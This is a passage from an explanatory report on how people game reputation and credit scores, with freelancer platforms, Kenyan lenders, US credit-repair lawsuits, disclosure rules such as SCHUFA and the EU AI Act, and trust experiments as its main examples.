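Freelancers' tactics vary just as widely. Kellogg Insight, a magazine published by Rahman's business school, describes how people on a platform called FindWork protected their ratings. Some offered a discount in return for a high rating, which is close to buying a review. Others asked a trusted client to split one project into several contracts so that the client could rate them several times. If a freelancer has ten ratings averaging 4.5, one more five-star rating raises the average to 4.55, but five from the same client raise it to 4.67. The higher average is misleading even if every rating is sincere.

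Some freelancers cancelled a job when they sensed the client was unhappy, giving up their pay to avoid a bad rating. They might have described this as self-defense, since one unfair client can do lasting damage, but future clients never learned about the jobs that went badly.

In Nairobi, only the score-makers' view is on record. Moonshot's representative called gaming an ever-present "adversarial problem" and gave the example of a phone used for 20 loan applications in ten days with four different phone numbers. That may well be fraud. The company also gave each phone an identifier to check whether other people were borrowing on it, though sharing a phone is common in rural Kenya and among poorer city dwellers, many of whom digital lenders say they want to reach. Mwesigwa and colleagues warn that score-makers who plan for gaming come to treat ordinary practices as suspicious, which gives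 them more reason to watch people.

If the lender offers a family less credit because they share a phone, other people's gaming has left them worse off, even though they haven't gamed anything themselves. The study doesn't report how often this happened.

### After an unexplained drop

Rahman's freelancers could not appeal a lower score or find out more about how the platform had calculated it. Some experimented with ways to raise it, while others did less on the platform. Withdrawing makes sense when any new job might lower the score for reasons nobody can foresee, but clients then lose access to some capable people.

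How freelancers reacted depended partly on how successful they already were. Rahman found that it also depended on how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their score had fallen. Freelancers who relied on it and saw their scores drop sometimes tried to persuade clients to deal with them privately, according to the Marxist Sociology Blog. The platform could suspend their accounts for this. Those who relied less on the platform looked for work elsewhere, though no other platform gave them the same access to clients.

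The hidden score therefore led some people to break a different rule. The platform earned nothing from private deals, so it lost out too. Rahman's study cannot show whether these freelancers would have been better off if nobody had gamed the old rating.

Bellesia (2023), in *Algorithms and their Affordances*, sees more room for freelancers to act, and objects that most earlier work emphasized the harm algorithms do to them and how little they can do about it. According to a Journal of Management Studies summary, the project used 66 interviews with freelancers on a major platform to examine how they interpret and respond to their scores. Bellesia reads Rahman's experimenters as evidence that people keep some control even when the formula is secret. But experimenting gives freelancers little control if they can't tell which attempts worked.

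In 2011, the retailer J.C. Penney dropped in Google's results for a publicly known reason. Many unrelated web pages had linked to its site, which pushed it up the results before the holiday season. Google lowered its ranking sharply after *The New York Times* exposed this. *J.C. Penney gets busted juicing its Google results* (Weintraub, 2011) reported that the company had apparently hired an outside firm to do its search optimization. J.C. Penney at least knew which links to remove, whereas a freelancer with an unexplained drop doesn't know what to change.

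Borrowers in Nairobi may not realize that they have lost anything, because Moonshot often offers a smaller loan instead of refusing an applicant. Its representative described two people who could each afford 20,000 shillings, one of whom had something worrying in their past behavior. The company would start that person on a lower limit and raise it if things went well. The representative did not consider this a penalty. The borrower cannot tell whether the company lowered the limit out of ordinary caution or because it suspected gaming.

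Some people inherit a bad credit record along with a phone number. Kenyan phone companies reassign numbers that have been inactive for a while, and many lenders identify borrowers by their number. A manager who had worked at a large phone company described numbers that had belonged to six or seven people, most of whom had taken digital loans. Mwesigwa and colleagues report that a number's new owner can be left with the previous owner's debt and even their place on a credit bureau's blacklist. Advice on raising a score would be of little use to the new owner until someone corrected the record.

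### The dispute over the word "gaming"

Ziewitz's fieldwork supports Miller and colleagues' objection that the word "gaming" reflects the score-keeper's viewpoint. A score-keeper decides which behavior to reward, people respond to the reward, and the score-keeper then calls some of the responses gaming. The Kenyan bank gave higher limits to customers with busy accounts, then treated attempts to make an account busier as manipulation. In an online broadcast about a government loan program, a senior Kenyan official told listeners that "your behavior is your property", which encourages people to think about how their conduct will look in the data. Kozlowska reports that Ziewitz wants designers and policymakers to stop dividing users into good and bad, and asks whether some of the behavior might be resistance to an unequal relationship.

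The objection is right about blame. The lending-circle member, the consultant and the freelancer who splits a contract could all give reasons for what they do, and none of them had a say in the rule. The objection is also right that the score-keeper can suspect people who have done nothing to affect their scores, such as families who share a phone.

But a misleading score does harm, whatever anyone calls the behavior behind it. A client who hires a freelancer on the strength of one friend's five ratings may get poor work, and a lender may not get its money back. Lenders also pass their losses on, so when gaming gets loans for more people who will not repay, the borrowers who do repay cover most of the loss. A product lead at a Kenyan bank said that 20 to 30 percent of new mass-market borrowers default and that good customers have to make up for bad ones. If a lender lends 1,000 shillings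 to each of 100 people and 20 of them repay nothing, the other 80 must each repay 1,250 for the lender to recover its money, before any other costs. If better scoring cut defaults to 10, the other 90 would each need to repay only about 1,111.

Kenya's Hustler Fund gives some idea of what may happen when a lender stops using such features. The government launched the loan program in 2022 for people other lenders excluded. The former phone company manager told Mwesigwa and colleagues that the fund ignored gambling and account turnover, which lenders usually rely on, and did not report defaulters to the credit bureaus. The Kenya Human Rights Commission put the fund's default rate at up to 68.3 percent. But the fund also took on riskier borrowers and removed a major penalty for not repaying, so this rate doesn't show how much the missing features mattered. Errors also harm borrowers in Kenya.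 By 2020 the bureaus had blacklisted more than 2.6 million people, about 15 percent of whom owed less than $2.

A score-keeper can address these problems without deciding who is to blame. The Kenyan bank's cap reduced what any customer could gain from a busy account, and the bank did not have to accuse anyone. Google could likewise have ignored the links to J.C. Penney's site from unrelated sites without determining whether the retailer or its contractor had arranged them.

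## Court cases and disclosure rules

Many American borrowers have paid companies to raise their credit scores, much as J.C. Penney apparently paid to raise its search ranking. Records from lawsuits against some of these companies show what the customers received. In the best-documented cases, the promise of a higher score was false or unsupported when the company made it, regardless of any later change to the scoring model.

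### What buyers of score boosts received

RCA Credit Services, a Florida company, sold places on strangers' credit card accounts from 2005 to 2008. It promised to lift credit scores "into the 700's in as little as 30 days", according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Federal Trade Commission v. RCA Credit Services, LLC et al* (2010). Customers paid from $500 to more than $3,000, depending on how many accounts they were added to.

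Most of RCA's customers seem to have received nothing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sued RCA in 2008. The FTC's *Plaintiff's Dispositive Motion for Summary Judgment* (2010) argued that the accounts almost never reached customers' credit files. A supplier of accounts testified to quitting because the work produced no results. One customer who paid $950 did get an account, but its limit was $3,800 instead of the promised $25,000, and the customer's score rose by "two or three points at most". RCA's records listed three customers whose scores had passed 700, and its owner could not name any others.

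Evidence from FICO indicated that the promise would have failed for most low scorers even if RCA had delivered the accounts. In a sworn statement to the court in September 2008, FICO vice president Tom Quinn said that in the company's tests, more than 95 percent of people scoring below 600 could not get above 700 within 30 days by adding such accounts. Duque-Ribeiro's *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization* describes simulations that a FICO scientist presented at the trial, in which added accounts rarely lifted low scores into the 700s quickly. FICO had a commercial interest in showing that its score was hard to game, but its result is compatible with the larger gains that Federal Reserve researchers simulated. Those gains went mainly to people with short credit histories, and someone at 580 needs more than 120 extra points to pass 700.

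RCA had advertised results in "as little as" 30 days, but another page of its website told customers to allow 60 to 90 days. The judge declined to rule on the promise without a trial because tests limited to 30 days could not settle whether it was false. After the trial, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida found the claim untrue or misleading. It ordered RCA and its owner to pay $351,529 and banned them from selling credit repair. The owner continued despite the ban, and the FTC later obtained a contempt order.

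A model update cannot explain what happened to these customers. RCA's website went down in November 2008, before lenders had much time to adopt FICO 08, and an account that never appears in a credit file adds no points under any model.

BoostMyScore, a Colorado company, sold the same product for $325 to $4,000. According to the FTC, the company promised to raise credit scores by 100 to 120 points within two to six weeks. The FTC announced a settlement with the company in March 2020, so no court decided how much customers' scores rose.

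Lenders' practices may explain part of the shortfall in this case. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Credit Repair Company Settles FTC Charges That It Deceived Consumers* (2020) notes the FTC's allegation that most mortgage underwriters, who assess applications, factor out piggybacked accounts. A customer could therefore have gained the points and still been refused a mortgage. BoostMyScore nevertheless sold the accounts as a way to get one, and nothing in the case suggests that underwriters changed their practice after customers had paid. The company took in $6.6 million from 2015 onwards, years after FICO had reduced the weight on these accounts, so the update did not end demand for them.

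The most detailed recent judgment concerns Key Credit Repair, a Massachusetts company that disputed entries in customers' credit files. The CFPB and the state sued it in 2020. Its website advertised an average rise of 90 points in the first 90 days, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts found in its *Memorandum & Order* (2024) that the company could not identify a single customer who had achieved this. A sales script claimed that typical clients arrived with scores in the 350s to 400s and left after six to nine months with 740 or more. At the company's usual prices, a customer who stayed that long would have paid about $700 to $2,000.

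Key Credit's owner said the 90-point figure came from reviewing thousands of credit reports in the company's first five or six years. The company was founded in 2007 and was still advertising the figure in 2018, so the average could have become outdated as scoring models changed. But the company offered no data to show this and did not track its customers' scores. The court found that it had made the claim recklessly.

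| Company | Promise | Fees | Judgment | Amount the company had to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA | Scores in the 700s in as little as 30 days | $500 to over $3,000 | $351,529 | All of it |
| BoostMyScore | 100 to 120 points in two to six weeks | $325 to $4,000 | $6.63 million | $64,863 |
| Key Credit Repair | Average of 90 points in 90 days | $99.95 to $289.95 at the start, then $99.95 to $189.95 a month | $36.2 million | $20,000, plus a $1 penalty |

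The last two companies could not afford their judgments, so the courts suspended most of the debt. Key Credit's $20,000 is less than 0.1% of what its customers had paid since 2013. The $1 penalty lets the bureau compensate customers from a fund financed by other companies' penalties, according to CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and Commonwealth of Massachusetts File Suit Against Credit-Repair Telemarketers*. The final order of December 2025 also bans Key Credit and its owner from credit repair for 25 years.

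The same fund paid for the largest compensation in this field. The CFPB announced that it was sending $1.8 billion to 4.3 million customers of a group that included Lexington Law and CreditRepair.com, or about $420 each. A court ruled in 2023 that the group broke a rule against charging for telemarketed credit repair before proving results. Under that rule, the seller can charge only after the promised work is due and the customer has been shown a credit report that confirms the improvement and was issued more than six months after it.

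That six-month wait gives customers some protection against model updates, although that may not have been its purpose. If a seller raises a score by 40 points and a new model removes them three months later, the later report may no longer show the promised result, in which case the seller cannot collect the fee. A customer who paid in advance would bear the loss.

The size of these judgments is a poor measure of how many people believed a false promise. In the Key Credit case, the court based restitution on the company's revenue because the company had charged all its customers too early. Regulators also tend to hear from dissatisfied customers. Someone who bought a place on an account and got a cheaper mortgage has no reason to complain, so the files cannot show what share of buyers ended up better off.

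In August 2026 the FTC obtained a temporary order against Credit Glory, which it accuses of taking nearly $200 million from consumers, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Wins Court Freeze on Alleged $200 Million Credit Scheme*. The court has not yet decided the case.

### The duty to explain a refusal

RCA's owner offered to teach customers "my insider secrets" for raising a score. FICO does not publish its formula, so customers had no way to check before paying whether another account would add 100 points. The law requires lenders to explain some decisions, but usually only after refusing credit.

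In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to the specific main reasons for the decision. Under Regulation B, a lender cannot say only that the applicant's score was too low. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and the main factors that hurt it, usually no more than four. Both duties still apply in December 2026, and neither law exempts complex models. Congress wrote these duties into statute, so the CFPB cannot abolish them by withdrawing its guidance.

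These notices reveal very little about the model. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. The lender also doesn't have to disclose the weight on that feature or the cut-off. The notice is therefore of little use to someone trying to game the model, but an honest applicant can't tell from it how much to change either.

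European data protection law restricts decisions made entirely by computer and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind them. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender's decision depends heavily on it. The person scored can then ask for a human review and contest the result, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organizations.

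*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a mobile phone company that refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the scorer must explain, in terms the customer can understand, how it used their personal data to reach the result. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that a scorer could instead show how far different data would have changed the outcome. A scorer that wants to protect a trade secret must submit the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

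Like recourse, this kind of explanation can become obsolete when the scorer updates its model. The ruling does not require the scorer to keep the same model until the customer applies again.

### SCHUFA's published score

SCHUFA introduced a simpler score on March 17, 2026 (Huertas, 2026, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*). It runs from 100 to 999 and uses 12 criteria (Particle.news, *March Rule Changes Hit German Consumers*). The criteria include the age of a person's oldest credit card, how long they have lived at their address and recent enquiries by companies. People can look up their score for free and calculate it themselves (Fiedler, 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*).

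SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, so its new published score could become a large test of whether lenders can safely use a score that everyone understands, but it is too early to judge the result. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that only about 25 percent of the companies that used its older industry scores had switched, and about half were expected to switch by the end of 2026. A customer may therefore study the published score and then apply to a company that uses a different one.

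There seem to be no published data yet on gaming of the new score. The closest evidence comes from complaints that German consumer advice centres received between March and May 2026. vzbv found that some people felt forced to consider their score before switching banks or other providers. A person who kept an account to avoid losing points, when a rival's cost 6 euros a month less, would spend an extra 72 euros a year without becoming any more likely to repay. They would probably see this as caution, but it is close to gaming.

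Other people complained that their grade had dropped when the system changed, even though their finances had not worsened. One had more than 300,000 euros in cash, no debts and a score of 695. Another described rising under the old system and falling sharply under the new one a day later. SCHUFA has said the old and new figures are not directly comparable, so some of these drops may reflect only a change of scale. The advice centres also recorded especially striking cases, which vzbv warns do not show how common the problem is.

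Even after SCHUFA published the criteria, some people said it had answered specific enquiries with general explanations or had not replied at all. One who wanted to correct the age of an address was told to provide an official certificate, which costs money. A new section of German data protection law, in force since November 2026, sets more detailed requirements for scoring, including which data scorers may use.

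### Whether openness invites gaming

The main argument for keeping scoring rules secret is that people can game a rule more precisely once they know it, as they did in the Kenyan experiment. This may also harm honest borrowers.

Defenders of openness reply that a secret formula doesn't stop everyone equally. People with money can hire an adviser, and people with well-informed friends can copy what worked for them. Others have to guess or trust a company like RCA. With a public calculator, an RCA customer could have entered one more account and seen within minutes that it would not bring them near 700.

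That protection helps only people who use the calculator. Most Germans had never looked up their score and hardly understood how it worked, according to a survey reported in Fiedler's *SCHUFA-Score* (2026). Fiedler, who writes for insurance and finance brokers, sees advice on scores as a new field for brokers. People who can get advice may therefore still have an advantage under open scoring, though openness makes bad advice much easier to expose.

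The harm from openness also depends on which features the score-keeper discloses. Where piggybacking is impossible, telling people that a 15-year-old credit card earns points is fairly safe, because nobody can make their own card older. Disclosing a large weight on the number of texts would do more harm, because that number is easy to change.

A long history at an address or with a bank is hard to fake quickly, but scoring these features can penalise young people who haven't had time to build one, however reliable they are. A 22-year-old told a German advice centre that SCHUFA's new score treated ordinary facts of being young as risks. If SCHUFA gave these features less weight to help young people, it would have to rely more on others, some of which might be easier to game. The best compromise depends on how well each feature predicts repayment among young people, which the complaints don't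 show.

### The EU's AI Act

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some forms of social scoring. Neither governments nor companies may use AI to score people over time on their social behavior or personal traits if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behavior.

A bank can still use a record of missed loan payments to decide whether to lend. But a city would probably break the law if it used AI to combine that record with other behavior into a general score, then refused childcare places to people with low scores. The ban therefore limits what a score-keeper may do with a score, whether or not people game it. It may still reduce gaming indirectly, because people have less reason to inflate a score that affects fewer parts of their lives, as Frankel and Kartik's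 model predicts.

Ordinary credit scoring of individuals is legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk when it uses AI. Providers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and allow human oversight. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider will also have to limit the risk that biased outputs shape the data it learns from later. A rejected person will be able to ask the lender to explain the AI system's role in the decision.

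These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027. The right to an explanation under data protection law applies in the meantime.

The high-risk category excludes AI systems that detect financial fraud. A tool that flags suspected gaming might qualify for this exception if its maker presents it as fraud detection, even though a false accusation can hurt an honest applicant as much as a low credit score. The scope of the exception will depend largely on how regulators treat tools with more than one use, such as a fraud score that a lender also uses to refuse loans.

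### The American rule on fake reviews

American regulators penalize the gaming of reputation scores directly. The FTC's Consumer Review Rule, which took effect on October 21, 2024, bans fake reviews, including those written by AI. It also bans paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, so it covers a seller who pays for bad reviews of a rival.

The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026). In the earlier example, the seller earns $15 on each sale and loses $15 on each refunded reviewer, so a fake review that brings in two extra sales gains the seller $15. If the FTC treated each review as a separate violation and collected the full amount, a chance of being caught of about 1 in 3,500 would wipe out that gain.

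The FTC has used the rule cautiously so far. According to Crowell & Moring's *Keeping it Real* (2025), the agency's first step was to send warning letters to ten unnamed companies on December 22, 2025. The letters drew on consumer complaints and information from the companies, and were not findings that anyone had broken the rule.

The FTC also continues to bring cases under its older powers. In July 2026 it settled with TruHeight, a company that claimed its products help children grow taller. Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer (2026) reports that the FTC had accused the company of violating the general ban on deceptive practices by publishing reviews from its own employees and from customers who had received free products or discounts in exchange for praise. The order sets a $4 million judgment but suspends most of it once the company and its principals have paid $750,000, because they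 cannot afford the rest. The case also covered unsupported health claims, so the judgment was not for the reviews alone.

Honest sellers cannot learn from any of this how a platform ranks products or when the ranking will change. The rule mainly targets businesses that create, buy or suppress reviews, and it places few duties on platforms that merely host their users' reviews.

### Warning people before an update

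None of these rules requires a score-keeper to warn people before it changes a model. American lenders must give reasons after they refuse credit, and the two European rulings concern scores that already exist. Under the AI Act, a provider that substantially changes a high-risk system may have to recheck that the system complies, but it does not have to give advance notice to the people it scores.

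A separate 2019 EU regulation on how online platforms treat their business users comes closest to such a duty. A platform must state the main factors behind its rankings in its terms and conditions, and must normally give businesses at least 15 days' notice of changes to those terms. A seller should therefore learn in advance that a main factor is changing, but not the factor's exact weight. The regulation does not cover borrowers, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing it.

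Some score-keepers give notice of changes anyway. The American housing regulator announced its new mortgage scores years in advance, and SCHUFA postponed the launch of its new score until more companies had switched, according to BIIA. Neither had to send people their old and new scores before the change, though someone about to apply for a loan would have found these more useful than a general announcement.

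A score-keeper that plans to add a feature people can easily change might reasonably worry that notice will help them game it. But notice of a plan to reduce a feature's weight can discourage gaming, as FICO's 2007 announcement apparently did with piggybacking. Some people might hurry to apply before the old rule ended, which would impose a cost on lenders during the notice period. However, fewer people would pay for a feature that was about to lose its value, and applicants following a lender's advice would know how long that advice was likely to remain useful.

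## Tests of whether scoring builds mutual trust

Someone who knows how a score works and when it will change can plan around it, but may not trust other people any more than before. A landlord who rents a flat to a stranger with a high credit score may believe that the stranger is decent, or only that the stranger has too much to lose by missing the rent. The landlord signs the same lease either way, so counting leases, loans or sales can't show which belief the score produced.

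### Trust and assurance

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi distinguished trust, the belief that a stranger is decent, from assurance, the belief that the stranger's incentives will lead them to cooperate. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi and Yamagishi, 1994) defines trust more exactly as a bias in how people judge a partner about whom they have incomplete information.

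Assurance often comes from long relationships. A shop that always buys from the same supplier runs little risk of fraud, because a supplier that cheated would lose all the shop's future orders. But if a stranger offers the same goods for 20 percent less, only a shop that is willing to trust strangers can take the offer. Yamagishi and Yamagishi argue that trust becomes more useful as people lose more by missing such chances.

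In Yamagishi's theory, Japanese people rely more on assurance from partners they already know, while Americans show more trust toward strangers. This contrasts with the common belief, which Yamagishi notes in *Cross-societal experimentation on trust*, that Japanese business runs on unusually high trust. The World Economic Forum's *This is how trust changes across cultures* (2018) describes research that fits the theory, in which Japanese participants were more willing than British ones to make costly commitments to a relationship when this lowered their financial risk.

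A public score gives strangers assurance that they will be dealt with honestly, because a cheat loses business from everyone who can see the record. It is harder to show that a score also creates trust. The clearest test would be to remove the score and see whether people still dealt honestly and expected honesty from others.

In *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) varied trust and enforcement in an experiment and found that trust can matter more when enforcement is strong. Assurance need not drive out trust, because even when enforcement makes a good outcome possible, people may still need to expect good conduct from each other to reach it.

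Trust is mutual only if each side expects good conduct from the other, and most scores rate only one side. A lender sees a borrower's score, but the borrower has no similar number for how often the lender raises its rates or changes its model. The score may therefore make the lender more confident in the borrower, while the borrower does what raises the score without trusting the lender any more.

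### Scores as memory among strangers

People who deal with each other every week remember who cheated, and a score can give that information to strangers who meet only once. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) tested this in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* with a simple market. A buyer and a seller each start with 35 units of money. The buyer can pay 35 for an item that is worth 50 to the buyer and costs the seller 20 to supply. If the seller ships it, both end up with 50. If the seller keeps the money and ships nothing, the seller has 70 and the buyer has nothing.

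Suppose that every later buyer can see the seller's record and refuses to deal with anyone who has ever cheated. Cheating gains the seller 20 once but loses them a profit of 15 on every later sale. If *d* is the chance of another sale after each one, honesty pays when

15*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 20

which requires a *d* of at least 57 percent. Even a seller who cares nothing for buyers will then ship the item, so the theory predicts assurance. It also assumes that a cheat can't simply open a new account.

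In the experiment, participants traded for 30 rounds. Some met a new partner each round and knew nothing about them, some could see a seller's past conduct, and some kept the same partner throughout.

| Market | Buyers who ordered | Orders that sellers shipped | Possible trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers without records | 37% | 39% | 14% |
| Strangers with records | 56% | 73% | 41% |
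| Fixed partners | 83% | 87% | 74% |

Records almost tripled the share of completed trades, but fixed partners completed a far larger share. Bolton and colleagues suggest that records did less well because a buyer who takes a chance on an unknown seller produces information that mainly helps other buyers, and so has too little reason to take the chance.

Sellers shipped much less often in the last rounds, when a good record was about to lose its value, which suggests assurance. But even in the market without records, where sellers had no financial reason to ship, they shipped 39 percent of orders. Some sellers therefore deserved trust, but buyers could not tell which ones.

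*The influence of trust score on cooperative behavior* (Shalin, 2019) compared trust scores with personal memory in a trust game. One player sends money to another, the amount grows on the way, and the receiver decides how much to return. Showing players a partner's trust score improved cooperation as much as showing the partner's ID, which lets them recognize someone they have met before. Unlike personal memory, a score still works when there are too many partners to remember.

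In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and others measured how much more buyers would pay a seller with a good record. An established dealer sold matched lots of vintage postcards, some under the dealer's usual name and some under new names. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1 percent more for the lots sold under the usual name. A dealer who cheated and then started again under a new name would lose roughly $800 on $10,000 of sales.

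The same dealer sold under both names, so the premium shows how much buyers relied on the record. It can't show whether they thought the dealer was a good person or just someone with a valuable name to protect. In a smaller test, one or two negative ratings made no measurable difference to what buyers would pay a new seller.

### When rewards hide motives

Rewarding good deeds can make people harder to judge, as Bénabou and Tirole argued in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006). In a simplified version of their model, people do good partly out of goodwill and partly for a reward of size *y*. Observers see the deeds but not the motives. If goodwill and the desire for rewards vary equally and independently, observers should put only a fraction

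1/(1 + *y*²)

of the difference between two people's good deeds down to goodwill. Without a reward, the fraction is 1. A reward of 1 cuts it to a half and a reward of 2 cuts it to a fifth. The formula has the same form as the one for retrained weights in Frankel and Kartik's model, where a lender sees a borrower's quality and gaming mixed together.

Suppose a town starts giving points for volunteering. More people may volunteer to earn them, but volunteers will look less generous, and some who wanted to show their generosity may stop. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the total number of good deeds can fall. Even if it rises, neighbors learn less about who would help them without points.

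That loss doesn't matter when people need only good conduct. A shopper buying a phone charger doesn't care why the seller ships it, but parents choosing a babysitter care about motive because no score records most of what happens while they are out.

*Digital Dystopia* (Tirole, 2021) considers how governments, platforms and other organizations that control information about people's behavior can bundle political or religious attitudes with information about how well someone treats others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that expressing an unpopular opinion is worth 10 to a resident. If opinions were published in a separate list, the resident might lose only 3, because few employers or neighbors would care. If the opinion instead lowered a general score that everyone used to judge honesty, the resident might lose 15 and would keep quiet.

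A score can also depend on who a person's friends are. Someone whose friend has a low score then has a reason to end the friendship, however well the friend has treated them. Tirole concludes that scoring people by their social connections strengthens control but destroys the social fabric. Bundling and guilt by association work best in a politically docile society with weak ties. The argument is theoretical, so it cannot show how often score-keepers use these methods.

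### Social scores in the laboratory

Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags (2024), in *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, tested a score that recorded only how people had treated their partners. They analyzed the choices of 148 participants, mostly students in Munich, who played in groups of four strangers. In each round, group members paired up for a trust game. Both players started with 10 units, and any amount sent was doubled. The game had a 95 percent chance of continuing after each round, so nobody knew when a good record would stop being useful.

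In the groups with scores, everyone began with a standing of A and could fall as far as E by returning too little. The sender could check the receiver's standing before deciding how much to send. Players in the opaque version saw only their letter, while those in the transparent version also saw their numerical score and the range for each letter. The remaining groups had no scores, but players who returned too little got a reminder to be fair.

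| Average result | No score | Opaque score | Transparent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount sent, out of 10 | 6.41 | 6.41 | 7.92 |
| Share returned | 52% | 59% | 67% |
| Gap between highest and lowest earnings in a group, per round | 3.97 | 1.84 | 1.26 |

The opaque score made receivers return more, but senders sent no more than in the groups without scores. By this measure, the opaque score improved compliance without increasing trust. The transparent score increased both the amount sent and the share returned.

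Senders also checked their partner's standing less often under the transparent score, 60 percent of the time compared with 71 percent. They may have come to trust the other members of their group, or relied on the score to make everyone behave well. Players with either kind of score reported more mutual trust afterwards than players without one, but the experiment did not test whether that trust would last without the score.

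Transparency also made senders harsher toward people with low standings. Under the transparent score, senders who checked gave a partner with a C about 6.7 units less than a partner with an A, other things being equal. Under the opaque score, the difference was 3.5 units. This can keep someone who once returned too little at a low standing, because a player who receives nothing cannot show that they have changed.

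Genevsky (2025), in *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust*, found that scores can also reduce trust. Participants answered questions about their education, finances and moral behavior, then received a grade of A, B or C that was actually assigned at random. In a trust game with 773 students, senders shared an average of 0.17 fewer of their 10 credits when they could see grades. In another game, 1,116 online participants also put less into a shared pot when they could see grades.

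The fall in the trust game is small, and repeated play may explain some of it because the round without grades always came first. This objection is weaker for the shared pot, where a comparison between separate groups gave the same result.

Receivers also returned about 0.38 credits less for each step down in the sender's grade, even when the amount sent was the same. Fear of betrayal can't explain this, because the sender had already taken the risk.

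In a further study, 557 students rated players whose past contributions they could see. Generosity improved everyone's rating, but giving $10 instead of nothing raised an A player's trustworthiness rating by about three-quarters of a point more than a C player's on a seven-point scale.

The Munich standings carried information about how a partner would behave and Genevsky's random grades did not, so the two sets of results are compatible. A score may help strangers trust each other when it reports relevant conduct and do harm when it labels them on other grounds. The experiments also differed in other ways, so they don't prove that relevance made the difference.

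Loefflad and Grossklags (2024), in *How the Types of Consequences in Social Scoring Systems Shape People's Perceptions*, examined why people comply with social scoring systems. Their 375 participants earned a good or bad score in a trust game, then imagined that their city used the score to award cultural benefits or to help decide university admissions. Participants also said how much they would return if the game began again and they received 20 units. Returning 15 would leave both players with the same amount. The EU now bans some uses of a score outside its original setting.

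People with good scores said they would return 14.5 on average, about the same share as they had first returned. People with bad scores said they would return 12.7, a share about 21 percentage points higher than before. Among good scorers, those who considered the system more legitimate planned to return more. Loefflad and Grossklags found no such link among bad scorers, so the bad scorers' plans look more like mere compliance. But the question was hypothetical, and the people who had returned least had the most room to promise more.

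### When people suspect manipulation

People may not use an accurate score because they suspect that someone has gamed it. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) studied this with market prices. Traders in these markets buy and sell assets that pay out if a particular event happens, so prices reflect what the traders know. Like a score, a price sums up information that its user can't check.

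Each of the 14 sessions had eight student traders and four student managers. One of three states was true. Half the traders could rule out one of the false states and the other half could rule out the other, so together they could identify the true one. The managers saw only the prices at which assets traded. They then voted for either a safe option worth 100 or a risky policy, from which each manager would gain 400 if it matched the true state and lose 400 if it didn't. Voting for a risky policy made sense only for a manager who was at least 62.5 percent sure that it matched.

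In some rounds, two of the traders stood to gain if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. Managers in half of the sessions knew when this was so. The others knew only that there was a 50 percent chance of it. The results for rounds in which nobody had a reason to manipulate prices show what suspicion alone did:

| | Managers knew there were no manipulators | Managers thought there might be |
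|---|---|---|
| Highest price showed the true state | 93% | 95% |
| Managers voted with the highest price | 89% | 76% |
| Average earnings from always following it | 343 | 374 |
| Average earnings implied by managers' votes | 312 | 237 |

The prices were just as informative under suspicion, but managers lost trust in them and gave up 37 percent of what they could have earned. The share of votes for the correct policy fell from 87.5 to 71.4 percent. That drop narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but the rise in votes for the safe option met it.

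With manipulators present, the highest price still showed the true state in about 70 percent of rounds, and following it paid better on average than the safe option. The managers' votes earned less than the safe option, even when the managers knew about the manipulators, because many voted against the highest price. A score-keeper that warns people about gaming should therefore also tell them how accurate the score still is.

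The experiment can't show how much suspicion costs lenders or shoppers, who have more experience with the scores they use.

### China's social credit schemes

The Chinese government has presented social credit since 2014 as a way to build a more trustworthy society. The system does not give every citizen a single national score, although many people abroad believe it does. *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, from Stanford's research center on the Chinese economy (SCCEI), reports that the system lacks a unified national framework. By 2018, 43 city governments had started pilot programs with differing practices, and most local schemes serve mainly to share data.

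Other parts of the system include regulators' records on companies and a court blacklist that can stop people who ignore judgments from buying plane tickets. The central bank keeps a separate database of loans. In March 2025, the government and the Communist Party issued 23 measures calling for unified rules for all types of entities, according to China Daily. The government published a draft social credit law in November 2022, but the law firm CMS has reported no further news of it.

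Some cities do score individuals. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?* describes Rongcheng, in Shandong province, as an exception among the pilots because it has used points to evaluate every resident since 2014. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* summarizes research on another local scheme, in a place it calls Meritown. Ordinary residents there earn points mostly in small amounts, such as 2 points for 10 hours of volunteering, while government workers have more ways to reach top grades such as AAA.

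Rural residents of Meritown face 28 percent of the penalties but get 6 percent of the reward opportunities. The figures for urban residents are 12 and 48 percent. Two equally honest people may therefore have different scores because one lives in a village. Local officials also have wide discretion, since the rules define many indicators vaguely.

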